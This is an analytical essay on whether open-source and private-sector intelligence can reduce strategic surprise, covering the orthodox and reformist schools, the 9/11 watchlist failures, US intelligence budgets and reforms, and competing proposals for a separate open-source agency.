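# Open-source and private-sector intelligence as a remedy for strategic surprise

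## What is open-source intelligence, and which debate about surprise does it enter?

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is analysis that answers a question using information anyone may lawfully obtain or buy. Its sources include newspapers and broadcasts, company registers, social media posts, satellite photographs and the position signals that ships transmit. Spy agencies, companies, academics, journalists, campaign groups and hobbyists all produce it. Attacks, revolutions and new weapons keep surprising governments that run large and expensive intelligence services, and advocates hope OSINT can help. Whether it can depends on why surprise happens, which scholars have debated since the 1960s.

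### Intelligence, warning and surprise

Intelligence is information collected, checked and interpreted so that a decision-maker can act on it. The US intelligence community consists of 18 government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Much of their material is secret, such as intercepted messages and reports from human agents.

Warning is one of the main jobs of intelligence agencies. *Early Warning Revisited*, Itai Shapira's study of Israeli military thinking, treats early warning as an intelligence product that lowers the risk of surprise, which is a more modest aim than prediction. In *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, Gary Gomez (2025) complains that politicians and journalists expect agencies to predict exactly when events will happen, which American agencies do not claim to do. His example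 is the fall of the Berlin Wall. On 9 November 1989, an East German official gave muddled answers about border rules at a press conference, crowds went to the checkpoints, and the guards let them through. Nobody could have forecast that evening, since even the official did not know what the answers would cause. An agency could still have warned that the East German state was weakening.

A strategic surprise is a major event whose occurrence, time, place or form the victim failed to expect or prepare for. The definition includes preparation because a government can receive an accurate warning and still be unprepared. In *Strategic Surprise*, Avner Barnea (2025) writes that the United States and Britain warned Ukraine's leaders of the 2022 Russian invasion and gave them the planned date, but the leaders disregarded the warnings. Barnea also counts events that did not start a war as strategic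 surprises, such as the 1973 oil embargo and the 1977 Egyptian peace initiative.

### Why the orthodox school expects surprise to continue

The orthodox school holds that no reform can eliminate intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous and leaders resist warnings. Its founding text is *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Wohlstetter asked how Japan could surprise the United States when American codebreakers were reading top-secret Japanese codes. She could not blame a simple lack of information, because Washington had foreseen most of Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments.

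She borrowed two terms from communications engineering. Signals were evidence that pointed to the coming attack, and noise was evidence that pointed elsewhere. In 1941 much of the noise plausibly suggested a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. The signals were scattered among several agencies. Ordinary bureaucracy slowed some and secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them, so no one at the centre assembled the whole picture. Hindsight makes the failure look like negligence because readers who know what happened on 7 December can easily pick out the signals. The book's foreword adds that the danger lies in "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials watch for the threats they know, whether or not those are the likely ones.

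In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts turned this history into a general argument, naming three obstacles that reorganisation cannot remove. Evidence is ambiguous, because the same troop movements can fit an exercise or an invasion. Judgment is ambivalent, because an honest analyst then has to hedge, and a hedged estimate leaves leaders free to believe what they like. Reforms atrophy, because the special procedures that follow a disaster lose staff and attention once the memory fades. Betts put most of the blame for major failures on the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. On this view, one cannot separate an intelligence failure from a policy failure.

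Betts illustrates the argument with the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Israel's commanders had thought an attack more likely in May of that year than they did in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the May danger seriously. When no attack came, he lost credibility and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, even when he was right. Even a correct warning may not earn credibility, because an attacker who sees the defender mobilise may call off the attack, making the warning look mistaken. Forecasters who always predict peace, by contrast, are right in almost every year but wrong in the years that matter. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950, denied every forecast of war that worried colleagues brought in, and boasted of having been wrong only twice.

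Betts thought each of the standard remedies reformers propose was either impractical or likely to create new problems. Planning for the worst case produces more false alarms. A devil's advocate, assigned to argue against the prevailing view, becomes easy to ignore once everyone knows that arguing is the job. After the 1973 war, critics of Israeli intelligence proposed reforms including a central evaluation unit, more independence for civilian intelligence and a special adviser to the prime minister. Betts listed six such proposals alongside their American counterparts. The United States had already tried a version of each, but its agencies also misjudged the war.

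James Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, reduces Betts's position to two propositions that are in tension: accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. Anyone who accepts both has little reason to expect more signals to help much, whoever collects them.

The historical record seems to support Betts. Azar Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, counts about a dozen twentieth-century wars that opened with a surprise attack, and argues that every such attempt succeeded. However, the count leaves out any attack that the aggressor cancelled after losing the advantage of surprise. Gat also denies that his finding makes warning useless. In the weeks before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence reported a large Syrian build-up but judged that Syria would not attack, and the army raised its force on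 the Golan Heights from 77 tanks to 177. The attack still came as a surprise, but Gat believes that the heights would have fallen without those tanks and a last-minute warning from an agent in Egypt.

### The reformist answer

Reformists accept that some surprises will always get through, but argue that many failures come from organisational faults that people can repair. Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007) makes this case about the attacks of 11 September 2001. She quotes Betts's remark that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures, and answers that American agencies before 2001 were nowhere close to the best. She blames the agencies' culture, career incentives and structure, which in her account delayed the CIA in telling other agencies about an al-Qaeda operative it had already identified.

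Betts and Zegart contradict each other less than the labels suggest. Even if some failures will always happen, there could be fewer of them, and the two schools disagree about how many fewer. History is a poor test of this, because nobody can know how 2001 would have gone with better agencies. After the September 11 attacks, American reforms created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the intelligence community and a National Counterterrorism Center. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) credits the reforms with progress and reports that gaps persist. Barnea notes that Israel, by contrast, never carried out the main changes its own commissions recommended, so no one knows whether they would have worked. He has at least one encouraging case, in which the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned a year ahead that the Shah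 of Iran would fall. Israel stockpiled oil, while the United States was taken by surprise.

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, offers a different diagnosis in his 2013 book on surprise attacks, which Randy Burkett (2017) reviewed for the CIA's journal. Dahl thinks Wohlstetter was wrong about Pearl Harbor, and that the United States had plenty of general warning but had never collected the specific, tactical information needed to act on it. He finds the same gap before September 2001. He also examined successes, which most of the literature leaves out, and lists 227 plots and attacks against American targets that failed between 1987 and 2012. New sources of information could contribute far more if Dahl is right than if Betts is, because another collector might gather the information that was missing.

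The Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 is a hard case for the hope that open-source intelligence can remedy strategic surprise. As *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) recounts, Israeli military intelligence had obtained the Hamas attack plan some 18 months earlier, and lookouts on the border reported that fighters were rehearsing it. Senior officers judged the plan beyond Hamas's ability. Some of the evidence was public. In September 2023, media in Gaza reported drills in kidnapping soldiers and "storming settlements". The article attributes the failure to psychology, organisation and politics. It argues that the prime minister discounted warnings that clashed with his priorities and had no reason to question the comfortable estimate that Hamas was afraid to fight. The public evidence agreed with the secret evidence, but it did not change the decision either.

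The work of Zegart, now a professor at Stanford University, has moved towards sources outside secret intelligence. In 1999 she set out to compare how well American foreign policy agencies had adapted to the end of the Cold War, and found that none had done particularly well. The attacks of September 2001 gave her a case to study in detail. Twelve years after *Spying Blind* appeared, she and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that open-source work would never get enough money or attention inside an agency devoted to secrets. Her later writing also covers commercial satellites, data companies and analysts outside government.

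### What counts as open

*The INT of First Resort*, the 2024 to 2026 open-source strategy of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives the official American definition of open-source intelligence (OSINT). It is intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that addresses a specific priority, requirement or gap. Publicly available information is what anyone can read, watch or request, such as a news report, a court record or an unlocked social media account. Commercially available information is data that is sold, such as satellite images or ship-tracking feeds.

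Purchasable data is open in a weaker sense than a newspaper is. In *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, Neil Ashdown (2022) points out that anyone with an internet connection can use Google Earth, but frequent, recent or radar imagery takes money, specialist skill and often a good relationship with the company that owns the satellite. People also disagree about what counts as an open source. Leaked databases are sold online for small sums, and some campaign groups treat them as open sources while others forbid their staff to touch them. A researcher who uses a false identity to enter a closed online group has moved some way towards spying. Governments may also face legal limits on sources that a private person can use freely. In *Debating Open Source*, Amelia Favere (2024), who spent 15 years in the CIA's open-source service, reports a former colleague's argument that restrictions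 on data about Americans keep the agencies away from a large share of what is for sale.

Such material becomes intelligence only after someone analyses it. Suppose an analyst buys a satellite photograph showing forty trucks at an army base. The photograph means little until the analyst knows when it was taken, how many trucks are normally there, what else could explain the extra ones, and whose question it would help answer. Ashdown contrasts fitting all the available pieces into a coherent mosaic, which makes a compelling story, with testing each piece separately before forming an overall view, which is good intelligence analysis. The temptation to tell the story is strong when the analyst is writing an article or a post.

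Interpretation can add so much to unclassified material that officials treat the result as secret. Wohlstetter used only unclassified sources for her study of Pearl Harbor, but according to Zegart, the Pentagon classified it and blocked its publication for five years. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), she was not allowed to read her own research for a time.

Government agencies and outside analysts work differently even when they study the same photograph. An agency analyst answers a question the government has set, sends the result to a known reader through closed channels, and is accountable for it to superiors and, through them, to elected representatives. Outside analysts mostly choose their own subjects, for reasons that range from curiosity to politics or profit, and they publish openly, so they lose control over who uses their findings. Ashdown describes the two systems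 as mirror images: government work is secret but has clear lines of accountability, while public work is largely visible but it is unclear to whom the analysts answer. He expects the quality of outside work to vary widely, and most outsiders to check their material less strictly than an agency would. He also credits them with speed, unusual combinations of sources and a readiness to challenge accepted views.

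### From radio monitoring to satellites and algorithms

Open-source intelligence predates the internet. The Roosevelt administration set up the Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service on 26 February 1941, as Favere notes, on the model of the BBC's monitoring service. This was before the CIA existed and nine months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. For decades afterwards, American open-source work consisted largely of translating the foreign press and reading obscure reports, according to *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

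The quantity and kinds of open-source material have changed, and so has who can get it. Private companies take and sell satellite images. People film troops and explosions on their phones and post the videos within minutes. Companies, courts and ministries put records online. Software can sort, translate and compare more of this material than any team of translators could read. During Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, people with no official position have counted destroyed vehicles and mapped the movement of the front, work that once required a state.

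American intelligence agencies call OSINT the discipline of "first resort" in their strategy. They reason that nobody should risk an agent or a sensitive intercept to get something a subscription would supply. Congress has been slower to act. The House of Representatives included major open-source reforms in its intelligence bill in 2025, but the final law left them out. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that a House committee tried again in July 2026, with a clause that would require the agencies to tell Congress how much money and how many people they devote to open sources.

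Analysts outside government do not share the habits and career incentives that Zegart blames for past failures, and by publishing they can warn both the public and leaders who would rather not hear it. But they also add to the noise that Wohlstetter described, and they cannot make anyone act. This leaves open whether spreading collection and analysis beyond government reduces surprise.

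## Why have US intelligence agencies been slow to adopt new technology?

Zegart argues that an agency's structure, culture and career incentives determine what its staff notice, and that these change more slowly than the world outside. Structure is how an agency divides work and authority between offices. Culture is what staff take for granted, including their idea of their job. Incentives are whatever earns promotion. She developed this argument in *Spying Blind* to explain the failures before September 2001, and later used it to explain why the agencies have been slow to exploit commercial technology and online data.

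When an agency receives a report about a dangerous person, its structure determines which office gets the report and whether other offices hear of it. Its culture affects whether people in that office think acting on the report is their job, and its incentives affect whether anyone experienced wants the task. The report can go nowhere even if everyone follows the rules, which is why Zegart puts little weight on individual blunders.

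Zegart (2023), in *I Spy a Problem*, reports that the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had 23 opportunities to penetrate the 9/11 plot and possibly stop it. In her account, organisational weaknesses led to failure every time. Her evidence comes from five years of research, in which she reviewed thousands of pages of declassified documents and interviewed 75 current and former intelligence and government officials.

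### The watchlist case

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were two of the hijackers who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon. In January 2000 they attended an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia that the CIA was watching. The agency obtained al-Mihdhar's photograph, full name and passport number, and found that he had a multiple-entry US visa. By March it had also identified al-Hazmi and learned that he was already in the United States.

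Between 50 and 60 CIA officials had access to this information, but for about a year and a half none of them told the FBI or put the men on the State Department's watchlist, which was meant to keep such people out of the country. Zegart explains that the CIA had never been in the habit of doing so, because its Cold War work had given it little reason to worry about terrorists entering the United States. A watchlisting programme existed on paper, but staff had no formal training, clear procedure or instruction to prioritise it. One officer later told congressional investigators that listing such people was "not incumbent" even on the CIA's special unit for Osama bin Laden.

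On 23 August 2001, 19 days before the attacks, the CIA finally told the FBI that both men were probably in the United States. The FBI gave the search to one of its 56 field offices and labelled it "routine", the lowest priority. The office assigned it to an agent who had just finished their first year in the job and had never led an investigation of this kind.

Zegart finds all three of her factors in that decision. The FBI assigned each case to a single office, which suited local crimes better than a nationwide hunt. Its culture centered on catching people who had already broken the law, and the bureau thought so little of intelligence analysis that it had rated the vast majority of its analysts unqualified. Agents built careers on convictions, so a search for two men who might never commit a crime went to someone junior.

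The men lived openly in San Diego under their real names, which appeared on rental agreements, credit cards and a California identity card, and in the telephone directory. They contacted several people whom the FBI was already investigating, and at one point they lived with an FBI informant. The directory was an open source that anyone could have checked, but only someone who knew the men's names and thought the matter urgent would have done so.

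Wohlstetter's warning about hindsight applies to all 23 opportunities. A researcher who works backwards from the plot will not see the other names that reached the same officials in 2000 and came to nothing. Zegart also concedes that intelligence failures often become public while successes often stay secret, so an outsider cannot calculate how often the same agencies, with the same habits, succeeded.

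This objection is weaker against the watchlist case than against the total. An inspector could have found in 1999 that the training and procedure were missing, without knowing anything about the hijackers, and the same faults would have kept other suspects off the list. It is much harder to know whether listing the two men would have stopped the attacks, since al-Qaeda might have replaced them.

### Would more money have helped?

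Lack of money is a rival explanation, and the 1990s seem to fit it. Intelligence spending fell by about 20 per cent in the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time of the attacks, told the 9/11 Commission that the intelligence community lost a quarter of its workforce in the 1990s. The CIA lost 16 per cent of its staff and 18 per cent of its budget after inflation. The agencies shrank by letting people leave, so they did not choose which skills to keep.

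Spending then recovered. Zegart estimates that it rose 49 per cent, from $60.4 billion in 2001 to $89.8 billion in 2022, both in 2022 dollars. The 2022 total consists of $65.7 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the intelligence community's own programmes, and $24.1 billion for intelligence that supports military operations. The government has since requested more for the National Intelligence Program, with a request of $81.9 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the same figure for fiscal 2027, a small cut after inflation.

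Zegart argues that budgets are probably not the cause, because the agencies failed to adapt to terrorism when money was short and are struggling to adapt to new technology when it is plentiful. She asks whether unlimited money would have helped the CIA and FBI find al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi. It probably would not have, because the CIA already had their names and the FBI already had other offices and more experienced agents.

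The argument is weaker as a general claim about technology, because two periods of failure can have different causes. Tenet testified that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, hired no new technologists in the 1990s while information technology was changing faster than ever. A lack of money probably did slow the NSA's adoption of technology in those years.

After 2001, the agencies did adapt. They expanded drone operations and worked much more closely with the military, and Zegart credits these and other changes with preventing another catastrophic attack on American soil. But she argues that by the time they had become good at fighting al-Qaeda, rivalry with China and Russia was the bigger problem. This suggests that a shock and a lot of money can change an agency, but may leave it well prepared for the previous threat rather than the current one.

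Zegart writes that nobody really knows how much money matters, though she suspects it matters less than people think. With rare exceptions, the government kept even total intelligence spending secret until 2007, and it still does not publish what each agency spends on each threat or technology. She also cites American health care and schools, where higher spending has not brought better results. Those examples show that more money can fail to help, but not what effect it had inside the CIA.

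### Five pressures

During the Cold War, government agencies invented technologies such as the internet and GPS, and companies commercialised them later. Now companies invent most new technology and sell it around the world. American agencies therefore have to adopt tools from outside, and their adversaries can often buy the same ones. Zegart describes five pressures that result from this shift and wider changes in world politics: more threats, speed, data, customers and competitors.

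US intelligence agencies spent nearly half a century focused on the Soviet Union and two decades on terrorism. They now also have to cover pandemics, climate change, great-power rivalry and cyberattacks. Oceans do not protect a country from hackers, and the most powerful countries are often the most vulnerable because they rely so heavily on computers.

Leaders have less time to decide. In 1962 President Kennedy had 13 days to study intelligence about Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 11 September 2001 President Bush had less than 13 hours to review evidence of who was responsible and announce a response. A cyberattack may be over before anyone notices it. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered a breach of the software firm SolarWinds, through which Russian spies had entered government departments and nuclear laboratories more than a year earlier. Moving faster is also risky.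 In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to a false news report of an Israeli threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons.

Agencies already collect more than their staff can read. One soldier serving in the Middle East in 2020 counted 10,000 classified intelligence emails in 120 days, or more than 80 a day.

The people who need intelligence have changed too. They now include the private companies that run most of America's critical infrastructure and the voters targeted by foreign influence campaigns, few of whom can read a classified report. The agencies have responded by making some intelligence public. In 2021 the NSA began to publish cyber warnings jointly with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. In October 2022 they released details of the 20 software weaknesses that Chinese state hackers were exploiting most, with instructions for defending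 against them. The United States also released intelligence to warn of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

Finally, governments have lost their monopoly on collecting information at scale. Companies, universities and volunteers can now collect, analyse and publish intelligence, and Zegart thinks they often do it better and faster than governments.

These pressures would strain even a well-designed organisation, so the agencies' struggles do not show that Zegart's explanation is right. Better evidence would be a useful opportunity that agencies could easily have taken but neglected because of how they are organised. Open-source intelligence is a fair test because the material is free or for sale, and reformers have recommended it for more than twenty years.

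### Two decades of open-source offices

The 9/11 Commission put an open-source agency on its 2004 organisation chart for a reformed intelligence community, but barely discussed it. None of the commission's five overarching recommendations, as listed in the House Intelligence Committee's August 2026 review of its work, concerned open sources. They called for a counterterrorism centre, a national intelligence director, an information-sharing network, stronger congressional oversight, and a stronger FBI and homeland defence.

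Congress went a little further in its 2004 intelligence reform act, which urged the new Director of National Intelligence to create an open-source centre and required the director to ensure that agencies used open-source information efficiently and effectively. In March 2005 a presidential commission on the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons recommended an open-source directorate inside the CIA.

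The director set up the Open Source Center at the CIA that November, building it on the old broadcast-monitoring service. In 2015 it became the Open Source Enterprise, part of the CIA's new directorate for digital work. Zegart and Morell, whom Favere quotes, would prefer a separate agency. They compared keeping open-source analysts inside the CIA to keeping the air force within the army.

The 2024–2026 strategy, which ODNI released in March 2024, addressed a different problem. Many of the 18 organisations were doing open-source work separately. The strategy called on them to coordinate data purchases, share more of what they bought, manage collection together and develop common skills, but it left the work spread across the existing agencies.

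In 2025 the House tried to write similar aims into law. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would have made named officials responsible for training, technology, data purchases, collection, partnerships and standards. Agency heads would have needed the director's approval to move more than small sums out of open-source work. All staff who collected public or purchased information would have had to take a standard course. In its summary of the bill, the House Intelligence Committee (2025) also promised to stop agencies from buying the same data twice.

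The bill would have repealed the open-source section of the 2004 act and replaced it with a requirement that the director ensure "efficient and effective use of open-source intelligence". Congress had given the director an almost identically worded instruction 21 years earlier.

The reforms were dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Congress included the intelligence act in the annual defence act, which the House passed by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025. The negotiators' explanation, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, gives no reason for the omission.

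Passing a law may not settle the matter. The previous year's act had ordered the intelligence and defence chiefs to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. In the same statement, the committees complained that the group still did not exist and that the agencies had not responded to repeated inquiries.

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its fiscal 2027 bill on 20 July 2026. The committee asks for figures on money and staff, and its bill would promote sharing, reduce duplication and make open sources part of how agencies decide what to collect. The bill would also require an evaluation of AI tools for open-source work. In June, Steube's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* had proposed a separate assessment of gaps in the agencies' open-source capabilities.

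The Senate committee had approved its own bill in May by 14 votes to 3. The bill's listed provisions include none on open-source offices. It would abolish the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, which Congress created to help agencies adopt commercial technology. Abolishing the unit would fit Betts's prediction that reforms atrophy.

By August 2026 both intelligence bills were out of committee, but the two chambers had not agreed on a text. The House had passed its version of the defence act in July, as Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) records, and the intelligence act could be attached to it again. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, after the election victories that Curlee's *After Good Faith* (2026) describes.

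The way agencies buy commercial satellite images is a clearer example of a structural fault. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, buys most of the commercial images, but the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for meeting users' needs. The Senate Intelligence Committee worries that the NRO's purchases do not match those needs, and that the mismatch has caused friction between the two agencies and shortfalls in basic imagery. The committee also complains of low funding for commercial images, so this case supports both the budget explanation and Zegart's.

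The open-source record fits her account but does not prove it. The same recommendation has recurred for two decades, which suggests a persistent obstacle. However, Congress itself dropped the 2025 reforms. There is also no public figure for open-source spending, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies have underfunded this work or quietly expanded it.

### Reasons for being slow

Some of the caution that frustrates reformers protects people and operations. A company that sells data to a spy agency may learn what the agency is looking for. The House's 2025 bill would have ordered the Pentagon to assess the counterintelligence risk of using commercial vendors in clandestine work. Senator Ron Wyden sought an amendment to stop companies from holding intelligence contracts while selling location data about intelligence officers, but the Senate committee rejected it by 9 votes to 8 in May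 2026. An agency that bought commercial data more freely would need to address both risks.

Legal limits on data about Americans may slow agencies down, but they also protect against government misuse of that data. Five Republican senators on the intelligence committee accuse the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office of collecting information on Americans who had no foreign connection, and the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would forbid the office to collect any information on Americans. The House's 2025 bill promoted the use of open sources but would have required agencies to purge information about Americans that they had gathered incidentally.

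Zegart's account covers what agencies notice and is less useful when leaders disregard them. Before the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned President Trump that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. According to Curlee, the administration underestimated Iran's willingness to do so. Senator Michael Bennet wrote in the Senate committee's report that senior decision-makers had apparently discounted American assessments that were less optimistic than Israel's. If leaders already had the warnings, better technology would not have helped much.

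Favere, who worked in the CIA's open-source offices, doubts that resistance to change is the main problem. She thinks nobody has stated the need for open-source reform clearly enough to justify the cost and disruption. She describes several senior officials nominally in charge, confusing terms and no clearly defined mission. Practitioners disagreed about whether the work should centre on data analysis or on knowledge of languages, media and culture. She quotes an open-source advocate who sat through dozens of meetings where, almost every time, an experienced official asked what open source was and progress stopped.

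Favere calls the leadership's failure to resolve the question "a healthy symptom of a functioning system", because a sensible organisation should not reorganise itself for a vague benefit. She notes that few of the prominent reformers have worked as open-source officers. But she still wants today's open-source leaders to press for a solution, because she thinks general understanding will never come without direction from the top.

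The history of counterterrorism partly supports both women. After September 2001 the need was unmistakable, and agencies that had resisted change for a decade reorganised, as Favere would expect. But the FBI had declared counterterrorism its top priority in a 1998 strategic plan, and three years later it gave the search for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi its lowest priority.

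## How is outside intelligence supposed to help, and does the argument hold?

Zegart does not expect the existing agencies to turn themselves into good users of open sources. She proposes a nineteenth intelligence agency that would work with unclassified material and deal with analysts outside government. Her argument has five steps:

1. Companies, academics and volunteers can now collect and analyse intelligence on a scale that once required a state.
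2. They can share their findings with anyone, because doing so exposes no secret source.
3. Agencies that prize secrets will go on neglecting open sources, however much money they have.
4. The government therefore needs a separate open-source agency, which would employ technologists and work with outsiders.
5. Secret collection could then concentrate on what only it can find out.

The new agency could hire scientists and engineers without making them wait months or years for a security clearance. It would have offices in cities where they already live, such as Austin and Seattle, and they could move between government and industry. Its staff would test new software on unclassified data and pass useful tools to the secret agencies. In Stanford HAI's *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021), Zegart also describes it as a place where government and industry could build prototype AI tools together.

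She came to the idea reluctantly. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview from shortly before her 2022 book on intelligence, she admits that every extra agency makes coordination harder, but she decided the new one was still worth having because "secret agencies will always favor secrets". She also sees open-source intelligence as a changing population of people and organisations with their own motives, skills and weaknesses, and thinks officials are wrong to treat it as one more kind of material to collect. In her view, the agency's most important job would be to work with these people and organisations continuously.

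### The rival plans

In June 2024 about two dozen practitioners from government and industry met to compare four ways of organising open-source work. *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024) reports what they said. The organisers had asked the speakers to argue their cases as forcefully as they could, so some of the positions may be more extreme than the speakers' own views.

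In *The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency* (2024), William Usher, a retired CIA executive, argues for a new agency inside the intelligence community. It would need 2,000 to 3,000 people and more than $1 billion. It would begin by buying, organising and sharing data, and would leave most of the interpretation to other agencies, whereas Zegart's agency would also work out what the data mean. Usher fears that a newcomer writing its own assessments would compete with the established agencies for policymakers' attention. He would, however, let it approve, change or block other agencies' purchases of open-source data.

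Chris Rasmussen, who created the government's public website for open-source reports, wants an open-source agency outside the intelligence community because he expects classified programmes to win every budget contest inside it. The Cipher Brief's *Establishing an Independent Open Source Agency Without Security Clearances* presents his plan, in which a large staff would mostly work without clearances and often from home. The National Security Institute's *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security* also proposes an outside agency, but a much smaller one, starting with $100 million and 100 civilian staff.

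Emily Harding of CSIS would strengthen the existing offices, as would the official open-source strategy. She suggested promoting the CIA's Open Source Enterprise so that its chief reports directly to the CIA's director. She thought a new agency would cause years of disruption and be no more likely to get money or authority than the offices it replaced.

Two of the plans rely on the private sector. Kristin Wood, a former CIA officer, proposed a non-profit consortium of companies and government that would find useful data, check sources and negotiate prices. It might cost only $20 million to run at first, with a few officials and 20 to 30 private-sector staff. Sam Gordy, president of the US arm of Janes, would outsource almost all open-source collection and analysis. Janes sells defence intelligence, so it could expect to gain. The plans can be combined. *Intelligence Innovation* (2024), published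 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the research organisation where Usher works, recommends a public-private partnership now and a dedicated open-source body later.

Gordy argues for outsourcing because companies pay less for staff and security and can expand quickly in a crisis. Officials replied that the government might pay for public material it now collects itself and lose the experts who can judge what it buys. Others worried that a foreign government might arrest one of the companies' sources abroad as a spy. Janes rates the access and reliability of about 700 such sources.

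Nobody can say which plan is cheapest. The prices differ mainly because some plans would take over much more of the work than others. Current spending is also unclear. Two senior open-source officials at the meeting acknowledged that budgets may record some open-source spending under other names. According to Federal News Network, the House's 2026 intelligence bill notes that only one part of the intelligence community has ever passed a financial audit without reservations.

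### Can outsiders do the work, and do they share it?

Outside analysts have made important discoveries. In 2020 they recognised a damaged building in Iran as a nuclear facility within hours, and in 2021 they found more than 200 new missile silos in China. It is less clear how much of a government's need for intelligence they could meet. At the 2024 meeting Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's senior open-source official, estimated that open sources could satisfy 60 to 70 per cent of American intelligence requirements. Brad Ahlskog, who directs open-source work at the Defense Intelligence Agency, thought the figure might be 80 per cent.

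Both men run open-source programmes. A percentage of requirements also counts a routine question about trade the same as one about a planned attack. David Gries had already written in the CIA's journal in 1991, before most people had used the internet, that open sources provided 80 per cent of analysts' information. The United States has suffered several strategic surprises since then, and the remaining 20 per cent may contain most of the information that would have prevented them.

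Adversaries can use open sources too, so wider access to data could help an attacker prepare a surprise as well as help a defender foresee one. CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* describes how the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, used commercial ship-tracking data to choose targets in the Red Sea. They attacked about 50 vessels between November 2023 and June 2024, sinking two and killing three people. China's army buys intelligence from at least five private open-source companies, according to Usher.

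Zegart is right that open-source findings are easy to share legally. An ally can see a commercial satellite image without waiting for an American official to declassify it. But much of the underlying data is expensive, and some is unavailable. Usher describes companies that buy a dataset and take it off the market, and academics who keep theirs private until they have published everything they can from it. Ahlskog and Randy Nixon, the director of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, said they could not afford all the commercial data their colleagues wanted, and that earlier attempts to lower prices by buying centrally had achieved little. This counts against one of the main savings Usher and Wood promise.

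The sellers also have an interest in reform. Defense One (2025) reported that companies including Babel Street and Graphika asked Congress that year to keep the open-source measures in the House's intelligence bill. Many of the outsiders in Zegart's argument are therefore vendors, though that does not make the measures a bad idea. Vendors can also withhold data, as the satellite company Planet Labs did during the 2026 war with Iran.

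All four plans assume the amount of open data will keep growing, but Pulju points to research on shrinking access to information in China. If governments keep sensitive material offline, open-source collectors may have to use methods that look increasingly like spying.

### Do secret agencies always neglect open sources?

The officials and practitioners at the 2024 meeting gave plenty of evidence that open-source intelligence is neglected. One said that colleagues treat open-source officers as second-class citizens and dismiss their work as clipping newspapers. Another described a subtler bias in the templates for the president's daily brief, which encourage analysts to list only a few sources and to favour formally issued reports, which are usually secret. Barrett called the years from 2010 to 2020 a "lost decade" for open-source budgets, and Nixon said that budgets had been falling while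 the supply of information grew rapidly. These speakers know the subject well, but nearly all of them wanted more money for open-source work.

Older articles in the CIA's journal complicate Zegart's claim that secret agencies will *always* favour secrets. Pulju summarises several from the 1950s and 1960s, when open sources provided most of what American analysts knew about Soviet military doctrine, weapons programmes and research. A 1975 article explained that after the Chinese army abolished insignia during the Cultural Revolution, analysts identified officers by counting the pockets on their uniforms. The agencies thus took open sources seriously when they had little else. Satellite photography later reduced their dependence on open sources for Soviet military subjects. This suggests that agencies neglect open sources partly because they have alternatives, so the neglect may ease if secrets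 become harder to steal.

In *How the Intelligence Community Has Held Back Open-Source Intelligence* (2024), Rasmussen finds "culture" too vague an explanation. He points out that open-source officers mostly hand material to other analysts and have no major publication, clear career path or school of their own. Other branches of intelligence acquired these as they became professions. He would have analysts write an open-source report first, publish it on an unclassified network, and add secret material in an annex. Agencies could do this without Congress creating anything, and it would cheaply test how much a new agency is needed.

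Readers may be part of the problem. Some participants said that officials chiefly value secret reports from the agencies, which President George W. Bush called "the good stuff". Nixon replied that this preference fades as officials gain experience. Usher found that his own readers rarely asked for an unclassified assessment and wanted the best analysis from whatever sources were available. A separate agency would raise the rank of open-source officers but could not make a president prefer their reports.

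### Would a separate agency fix it?

Zegart's comparison with the air force, which got more money and attention after it left the army, is a reasonable argument about budgets. An agency head can argue for funds in meetings that the chief of a CIA office does not attend. However, participants in the 2024 meeting thought the total intelligence budget was unlikely to grow, so the money would have to come from other kinds of collection. Nobody seriously proposed a specific cut.

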